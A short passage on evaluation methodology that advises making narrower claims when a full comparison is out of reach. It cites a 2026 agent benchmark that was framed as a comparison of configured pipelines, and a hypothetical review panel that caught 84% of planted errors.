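An evaluator who lacks the resources to run a comparison can make a narrower claim instead. *RubricAtlas* (2026) tested ten models as research agents in the same harness, once per task and with each provider's default sampling settings. The models' effort levels were not on a common scale, so the paper presents the results as a comparison of configured pipelines, not of models with equal budgets. The firm could likewise report that its panel caught 84% of the planted errors in 50 drafts by one writer, without claiming that three reviewers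 are better than one.
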